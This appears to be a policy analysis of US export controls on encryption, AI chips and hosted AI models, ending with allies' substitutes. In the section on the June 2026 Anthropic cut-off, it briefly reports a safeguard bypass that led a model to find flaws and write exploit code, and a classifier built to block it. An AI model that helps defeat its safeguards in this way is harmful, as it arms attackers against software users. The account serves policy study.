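Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is better evidence that the controls helped a foreign rival. The export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers had only 40-bit encryption, which was too weak for banks. Brokat sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to a customer's session. By 1998, according to the Commerce Department's advisers, it had half of the European market for internet banking software and a 20-person office in the United States. By then, encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, because it had used its position to sell banks other software.

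The banks' customers could keep their American browsers because Brokat replaced only the part that US rules had weakened. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product. This was much quicker and cheaper than building a rocket, because the strong algorithms were public, several came from outside the United States, and a small company could write the software. When the US government held an open competition in 1997 for a new encryption standard, ten of the fifteen entries came from abroad, and in October 2000 it chose one from Belgium.

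American companies also found ways around the rules. Sun, RSA and PGP bought encryption expertise abroad and kept it there so they could ship products from countries with looser restrictions. The US government then had less control over software that American companies owned.

The administration dropped its main demand after about two years. In 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit encryption to nearly all countries after a single review, without requiring a promise to develop key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers, and it published the rules on 14 January 2000. In October 2000 it further eased exports to 23 countries, including all the EU members. *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, George Washington University's later page on the project, suggests that the 1999 survey arguably contributed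 to the change. It may have, but the administration had already begun relaxing the controls in 1998.

James Lewis, in an article for the think tank CEPA, argues that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the encryption controls ended. He says the Americans then outcompeted them and came to dominate internet software and services. If so, customers can return quickly once a control is lifted, though satellite component makers reported the opposite. Software customers can switch more easily because they do not have to requalify a part for use in orbit.

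Lewis gives no sales figures, though, and the Americans may not have had much to win back. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that the American software industry still dominated world markets and that its encryption remained the main choice wherever strong encryption was not available. The industry's later success in search engines, online shops and cloud computing probably owed little to the encryption rules. The safest reading is that several years of strict controls did American software companies no lasting harm.

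Under the new rules, exporters no longer had to give anyone a spare key, the safeguard the government had wanted. The government could still review encryption products before export and require reports on some sales afterwards. It also kept the power to decide on sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). American companies could compete again because Washington had stopped asking for a spare key, so the return of their customers did not restore its ability to read encrypted messages.

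## The AI Diffusion Rule and later chip controls on partner countries

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It offered companies in much of the world more American AI chips if they accepted conditions on where the chips went and how they guarded them. Washington had offered software companies a similar bargain in the 1990s, when it made encryption easier to export if a third party held a spare key. The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, before its main requirements took effect. A narrower rule has been in force since 19 November 2026.

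### Three groups of countries

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains how the rule divided the world.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No limit |
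| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country |
| Third | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Licences normally refused |

Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle group, including Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Portugal. CSIS thinks officials also judged countries unofficially on whether their own export controls were strict enough to stop companies from passing chips on to China.

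Each country in the middle group could import computing power equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the industry standard, up to the end of 2027. That many H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion. The cap would have allowed only about 13,000 of the newer, more powerful GB300s. Orders of up to 1,699 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A company from the middle group could also apply to exceed the cap, up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. To qualify, it had to meet strict security requirements, show that it was cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers, and get approval from four US departments.

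According to CSIS, the aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10²⁶ operations, counting every calculation used to train a model. The cap alone would not have guaranteed that. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40 per cent of that in training, so the 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months. But a country would have had to put its whole allowance into a single cluster, and by 2027 the frontier would have advanced.

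American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the first group as a whole, with no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the basic allowance for the whole country. To use this route, it had to meet 19 requirements, such as vetting staff, reporting installed chips and protecting model weights from theft. It also had to notify the authorities when it trained an advanced model.

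The rule would have kept most large-scale AI in places the United States could supervise, either because they were in allied countries or because an approved company ran them. CSIS reads this as an admission that Washington could not police every data centre, so it tried to reduce the number of spare chips in circulation.

### The first control on model weights

The rule also created classification 4E091, the first US export control on the weights of closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times what models such as GPT-4 had used, so it was aimed at later models. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad or transfer them within a foreign country, although approved companies could have sent them to the first group without one.

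The control applied to copies of the model weights. A customer in Warsaw could still have used a US-hosted model, so leverage over such customers on safety would have remained.

Foreign developers had an incentive to publish their models' weights. If a company in India trained a large enough model on US-controlled chips, the weights fell under US export law unless the company published them. CSIS warned that this could push middle-group countries towards open-weight development, where China was already the largest contributor. Satellite makers had a similar incentive to build ITAR-free satellites, but publishing weights costs much less than redesigning a satellite.

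### The objections and the defence

Morrison Foerster reports that industry and US partners and allies protested against the rule. It put Poland and the Baltic states in the same group as Yemen, although they had strongly supported American security policy, particularly after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Malaysia had the most to lose commercially. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and the country expected to have more than any other except the United States and China. The American cloud company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have put Oracle over the 7 per cent limit, and one of its executives published a series of attacks on the rule. But the Chinese demand that made Malaysia attractive to investors also concerned Washington. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts there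 by 2027.

Defenders of the rule could say that it would change little for most countries. The United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the first group as a whole had more than three-quarters. Few middle-group countries were serious contenders to build frontier models. Some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained, because they had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, also could not replace Nvidia soon, since CSIS judged its chips to be at least one or two generations behind.

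CSIS accepted most of these facts but thought a government with little chance of building a frontier model might still resent a foreign rule against trying. It expected the middle group to respond slowly, perhaps by jointly developing AI systems that were less advanced but good enough to give them some independence. It also conceded that annoying these countries might be worth it if human-level AI was only two or three years away. Winter-Levy found that advocates of control and advocates of diffusion disagreed about this timing.

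### What four months can show

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. Classification 4E091 was still in the regulations, but unenforced, when the department sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

No country ever reached its cap, so the episode does not show what countries do when they run out of American chips. Alcatel needed about three years to offer an ITAR-free satellite, and nobody could have planned and built a data centre around Chinese chips in four months. The fact that no partner made such a move in early 2025 is therefore poor evidence that partners would have tolerated the rule.

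Partners first responded by complaining to Washington, and a result followed quickly, whereas satellite customers and suppliers had waited more than ten years for a review. If allies expect a strict rule to be gone within months, they have much less reason to pay for a substitute.

It is harder to tell whether the rule did lasting damage to trust. Governments have talked far more about sovereign AI since the rule was issued, but they have had other reasons to do so, including tariffs and disputes over data.

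Washington also voluntarily gave up some safety leverage. When it dropped the caps, it dropped requirements that would have made approved companies protect model weights and report large training runs at their data centres abroad.

### Selling American AI abroad

The Trump administration chose instead to promote exports. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of US companies compete for federal support to sell foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and software. The reasoning resembles that of Winter-Levy's diffusion camp.

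*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that this is unlikely to satisfy buyers. The administration had said that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, which in practice meant buying American, but buyers defined it differently. Britain's AI minister described it as having enough leverage to guarantee access, and in February 2026 delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration calling for "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms.

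CNAS recommends that the programme offer these buyers more control. It proposes subsidising "confidential computing", which lets a customer run a model on sensitive data without exposing it even to the cloud provider. It also proposes including American open-weight models in the packages after testing them for dangerous capabilities. Both measures might well keep customers, but they would also make it harder for a provider to spot misuse or cut off a dangerous user. The United States could therefore keep its market share and still lose much of its leverage over safety.

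CNAS also warns governments about the risk of keeping all their data at home. Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and local rules on where data could be stored had limited the use of backups abroad.

The Emirates are the clearest case of a country accepting conditions in exchange for chips. They had spent months negotiating over a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 when the Diffusion Rule appeared. In May 2025, the month the rule was dropped, they agreed with Washington on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies were to run data centres. They promised to strengthen protections against the diversion of American technology and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

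These terms dealt more with diversion and investment than with how anyone would use the models. Still, the Emirates, a wealthy country with ties to China, chose to accept American supervision, and their export status improved in July 2026. This supports the view that controls give the United States leverage, although the Emirates were bargaining for access they had never freely had. An ally that loses existing access may be less accommodating.

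### The rule of November 2026

The new rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Megaspeed allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). The company denies wrongdoing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the grounds that companies there are more likely than usual to divert them. All five were in the middle group in 2025. The new requirement has no cap, and the Commerce Department can add other countries to the list. No licence is needed if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter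 files reports.

A separate control covers chips for data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, including their foreign subsidiaries. It narrows a gap that *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces to 2009, when the bureau decided that its rules did not cover renting out computing power over a network. The bureau confirmed that position in 2014.

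"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips. At the price CSIS used, these would cost roughly $19 million, a small amount for an AI data centre. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

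Close allies are affected only if they have Chinese customers. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), an economist's analysis, mentions deals already under review in Japan and possible consequences for ByteDance's data centres in Finland. Both countries had unlimited access to chips under the Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system.

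### How the five countries reacted

None of the five governments announced that it would look for other suppliers. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there used their chips (Tham 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore had relatively little to lose, since Nvidia booked 22 per cent of its chip revenue there but only 1 per cent of the chips were used in the country. Singapore and the United States agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access". A Thai vice-minister told CNBC that Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China, and Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule.

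Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with the rule and asked Washington to clarify the licensing terms, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) had reported on 12 November, before the rule came out, that the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their use of chips. Such a law would let Malaysia itself carry out some of the oversight that Washington wanted.

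Malaysia showed some resistance on 1 December, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that the country would accept American conditions for American companies but not for Chinese or other investors. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) shows that he was talking about chips made in Malaysia, not licences to import chips. He added that the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

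In Brazil, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported only that the government was assessing the effects. The rule does not say why Brazil is on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives a project at the port of Pecém as the most likely reason.

Banks reacted faster than governments. Three days before the rule came out, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that banking executives said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), a property consultant said that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers might struggle to raise money.

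### American-run data centres or other suppliers

The exclusion for US-headquartered companies gives them an advantage over local ones. Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each want 10,000 chips for a site in Johor. The American company's supplier only has to file reports. The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and may not get it, so a bank would rather lend to the American project.

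Under the November rule, a Malaysian company that wants computing power can avoid the delay by renting it from an American company. This should steer ordinary customers towards US-run data centres, where American companies can check who is using the chips. Under the satellite rules, by contrast, a customer could save time by leaving an American supplier.

Local property owners would not necessarily lose from this. Garcia Herrero estimates that 84 per cent of data-centre capacity in South-East Asia is in buildings whose owners lease the space to others. An owner could replace a Chinese tenant with an American one, whose chips would need no licence. But she also estimates that 32 per cent of capacity across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese links, or up to 63 per cent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. It is still unclear whether American cloud companies want that much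 space.

The other option is Chinese hardware. In Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), a data-centre expert said he expected operators to look for customers outside China or adopt other chips, including Chinese ones, which he said still needed time to mature. According to Garcia Herrero, leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100. An operator would need roughly 2,200 to 4,000 of them to match 1,000 H100s and would use more electricity. Chinese AI companies also want these chips. These constraints make a large switch unlikely in the next year or so.

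In the longer term, the rule may make Chinese chips a better alternative. An industry insider told Yicai that Chinese internet companies would build new computing centres at home with domestic chips in 2027, even if that was slower and less profitable, and that this would speed up the Chinese chip industry. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect after the 2007 controls, when Chinese firms increased their research. If the chips improve and supply grows, South-East Asian operators will be able to buy them instead of American ones.

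Designing their own chips is a harder way for the listed countries to avoid US controls, because the November rule also makes it more difficult for their designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad. Garcia Herrero writes that companies such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make chips designed in the four South-East Asian countries. ITAR gave Washington no such power over European satellites built without American parts.

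The exclusion is least useful to governments that want to own their computing power. Brazil's federal government plans to buy a supercomputer, and Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, lists it among the projects the rule could affect. Brazil could avoid the licence by renting from an American company, but then it would not own the machine. If the US government refuses the licence or takes too long to decide, Brazil will have a stronger reason to consider Chinese chips than a Malaysian company has if it only needs somewhere to run its software.

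## The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models

The Diffusion Rule would have let foreign customers keep using US-hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its models to find security flaws in software.

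Officials already had reason to worry about what Mythos models could do. In April Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. That version was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. According to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that the head of the National Security Agency had told him Mythos broke into almost all of America's classified systems within hours.

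### The letter and its withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It applied to every country and to any foreign person "wherever located", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

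The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Americans could legally have kept using both models, but they lost access too because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available everywhere.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
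|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Lutnick granted the exemption of 26 June in a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to "trusted partners" listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, gives the number of organisations but notes that nobody had named them. Four days after the letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls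 on both models.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main one. In over 99 per cent of cases it blocks the bypass that had alarmed the government, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, prompt reports of serious ways round its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work that was already under way. So the controls produced safety commitments from an American company, but Anthropic's account mentions none from a foreign government.

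### Why the government acted

A paper by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, reportedly triggered the cut-off. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused. An unnamed official had also said that the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the government had made its own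 assessment (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic disputed that the finding mattered. It said every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in selling its model, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software vulnerabilities who reviewed the Amazon paper, thought the techniques mainly helped defenders. She was among about 100 security professionals who signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean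 carrier*.

This evidence is a good response to concern about the bypass that Amazon reported, but a weaker response to the broader fear that somebody would find a better one and unlock the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself had said that probably no provider could make a model fully resistant, and that somebody was likely to eventually find a bypass that worked across many kinds of attack. It was relying on monitoring to catch people who used one.

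The other reported trigger was a South Korean telecoms company that White House officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic had sent the administration a list of 111 organisations due to get early access to Mythos, and then added about 50 more, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. White House officials told the Washington Post that they had been considering export controls for weeks, and Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, connects this with their discovery of the company on the list.

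Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, which denied having any ties to China. Its Chinese business had only seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024. Other companies in its parent group have large interests in China, but one of them, the chipmaker SK hynix, had received access to Mythos in the same round.

Whatever the truth about SK Telecom, Anthropic removed the company as soon as the White House asked, before anybody had threatened export controls. The episode may have made officials trust Anthropic less, but it doesn't explain an order against all foreigners.

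The administration was also in a long quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", the first time an American company had received that designation, and the two were still in court over it. The Economist suspected that export controls were a convenient way to hurt the company and that the harm to foreigners was incidental. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks the government may have wanted to take Fable away from Americans as well.

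If the US government issued the order out of dislike for Anthropic, the order is weak evidence of how it meant to treat allies. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so that dislike cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about that risk, but knows of no precedent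 for responding with a licence requirement for every foreign person.

Neither ground helps the government unless letting a person use a model counts as exporting something. The Commerce Department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and its opinions stating this were still on its website in June 2026. The 2018 act also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

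The government's best reply is probably that access to a model may eventually give away much of what its weights contain, through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and turn it into object code, which machines run. An expert can, with a lot of effort, recover source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a controlled release.

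The comparison works only for foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion of object code is part of the deemed-export rule. For a user in Paris, the question is whether a reply sent abroad contains any part of the model. When the Commerce Department addressed remote use of chips that November, it applied the licence requirement to the chips, which did not resolve that question.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later. Doubts about the order's legality had not helped any ally in the meantime. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it the same evening, as any other company facing criminal penalties probably would have.

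### Who lost access

Many allied governments had spent months obtaining Mythos for their ministries, banks and companies. The Economist reported that all of them lost it overnight, including Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended the offer within days.

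The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies. An American official said that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of a New York Post story. On paper, the June order treated Britain the same as China. That was harsher than the satellite rules, under which allied buyers mostly faced delays.

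Britain's AI Security Institute lost access too. Before the launch, the institute, American officials and private companies had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The order therefore shut out some of the people best able to judge how serious Amazon's finding was.

The ban would also have shut out many of Anthropic's own researchers. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said that barring foreign nationals essentially meant stopping a company's AI research. She thought allies could take some comfort from that, because Washington could not keep it up for long. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, so the ban locked most engineers out of their own models. Their conclusion goes too far, because the rule does not count citizens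 or lawful permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born. Still, Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

Most European users lost little in practice. Shamir points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable to Fable in ability, remained available, and that few European public services depended on American models. Cyber-defence was the main exception. He expected the controls to end soon, for much the same reason as Toner, and they ended eleven days after his article came out.

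### What allied governments said and did

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, the following week. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched access on and off like a light, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, Newsday (2026) reported.

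At the close of the summit, Macron said the answer to these dangers could not be "a lack of cooperation between democracies". He announced plans for a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share information about cybersecurity, with ministers due to meet in September (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He didn't question keeping such models from authoritarian governments, but he objected to allies being denied access too.

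Politicians further from the negotiations were blunter. Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz and said "the AI war has already begun", according to Techstrong IT. Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right also called for AI sovereignty. In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat said every nation would now be asking what it needed to achieve sovereignty.

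Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not keep relying on access "that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", CEPA reported. But she also argued that Europe was better off without these particular models because their safeguards were too weak, a view closer to Lutnick's than to Anthropic's.

A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the case "further underlines" the need for technological sovereignty. The Commission had already published a plan to reduce reliance on American cloud services, chips and models earlier that month, before the order. The order could not have been the reason for the plan, though it was a good argument for it.

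Meanwhile, the same governments moved closer to the United States in other ways. In late June, with the controls still in force, the EU and several European countries joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure supplies of minerals and other inputs for AI. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Regnier said on 1 July that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. He added that European legislation was not up for negotiation.

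A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and build around it where they couldn't. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it stands to gain if governments build around the American system. The Commission's actions fit his claim that governments would work with that system where they could.

One reason for allies to keep using American models is that they would need American help to replace them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment asked Europeans whether an administration that had just refused them Fable would let them "buy enough frontier chips to train an unrestricted Fable clone".

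The Economist suggested a precedent in which an ally developed the technology itself. Britain shared its early nuclear-weapons research with the United States during the Second World War, but in 1946 the McMahon Act cut off cooperation with every foreign country. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown that it could build its own bomb. The case suggests that a complete cut-off can provoke a much bigger effort than the satellite delays did. But that cut-off lasted years rather than weeks, and Britain already had nuclear scientists and research to build on, whereas few countries have the equivalent in frontier AI.

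### Could the order have prevented harm?

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government might use to decide whether to restrict a model. The first is whether the model lets an adversary do materially more than other available models would. The second is whether the model has a dangerous capability, even if rival models have it too. The second test would cover far more frontier models, because almost all of them have some capability that an official could call dangerous.

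Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second test. Nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. The second test is also easier to apply, because to use the first properly, officials must know what every other model in the world can currently do.

Anthropic withdrew its hosted models in an evening, but a provider can't take back attack code it has already supplied or a rival model that somebody has trained on its answers. Some reports said that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by training on its answers. Hoefer notes that the reports rested on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. If the reports were right, they would justify acting quickly against that group, but cutting off the Australian government would still have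 added little.

Graylin and Rosenwasser, who take the other side, accept that a Mythos-class model could help an attacker if its safeguards failed. But they argue that denying access no longer works and leads foreign customers to see American AI as a risk. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai published an open-weight model and advertised it as free of borders. They see this as the market's response to the order. Z.ai must have finished the model before the order, though, so the order could have affected only how it advertised the model.

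They also say that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth also came before the cut-off. Shamir's explanation is that customers often choose Chinese models because they are cheaper and good enough for the job.

For Fable 5, the argument against the order seems stronger. Models that anyone abroad could already use, one of them Chinese, gave the same result as the bypass, so the order denied an adversary very little. There was a better case for restricting Mythos 5, but Anthropic had already restricted it, and the administration was reviewing the list of users. It was also doubtful that the order could be enforced. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, said hackers can buy American identities on the black market,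 and people in China were already using Claude despite Anthropic's own ban. The order might therefore have kept out allied ministries, which would have obeyed it, but not criminals.

### Which allies get the strongest models

At the G7 summit, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. CEPA warned that this would make access a privilege that Washington could grant or remove, and that allies would compete for a place on the list. By early July, this arrangement was more or less the American position. Fable was available to everyone again, but the administration was still deciding which foreign organisations could use Mythos, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

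Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help to design such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". European members of NATO had similar complaints before the alliance's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they were demanding access to the most capable models while building their own military AI. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use any capability open to their adversaries if they moved first. Stanciuc expected the argument to stay outside the formal sessions, since the official programme would barely mention it.

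The administration's preferred process dates from before the cut-off. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. Federal agencies had until August to set up a formal way to assess what models can do in cyberattacks.

Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on frontier models. He also said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the Anthropic letter, and said none was required to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual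 companies.

Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models were of concern. Allies could then also see which models they might lose. In November, however, the Commerce Department removed the classification for model weights from its list.

Allied governments regained access unevenly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute to test, though comparable American organisations had received it. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to The Next Web. Anthropic gave no reason. British officials thought American companies were falling into line with the administration. If they were right, the administration may be able to keep a model from an ally without sending another letter.

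Other evidence from the same month was less gloomy for Europe. OpenAI let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the EU first lost access, though it did not get Mythos 5.1.

So far, the British exclusion looks more like an exception than "just the start of what is to come", as Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it. In December the AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes results from its test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

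## What allies can build instead, and how fast

An ally that loses access to a US-hosted model can switch to another American supplier, run an open-weight model on its own servers, train a national model that falls short of the frontier, or try to build a frontier model. These options differ widely in cost, speed and how much influence Washington keeps.

| Substitute | Cost | Time needed | Gap behind the best public model | What Washington can still do |
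|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another US supplier | About the same as before | Days | Little or none | Monitor use through the host, set conditions, cut access |
| Open-weight model on domestic servers | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Weeks, if the ally already has chips | About three to eight months | Withhold new chips |
| National model below the frontier | A few million dollars to adapt a foreign model, more to train one | Months | Large | Withhold new chips |
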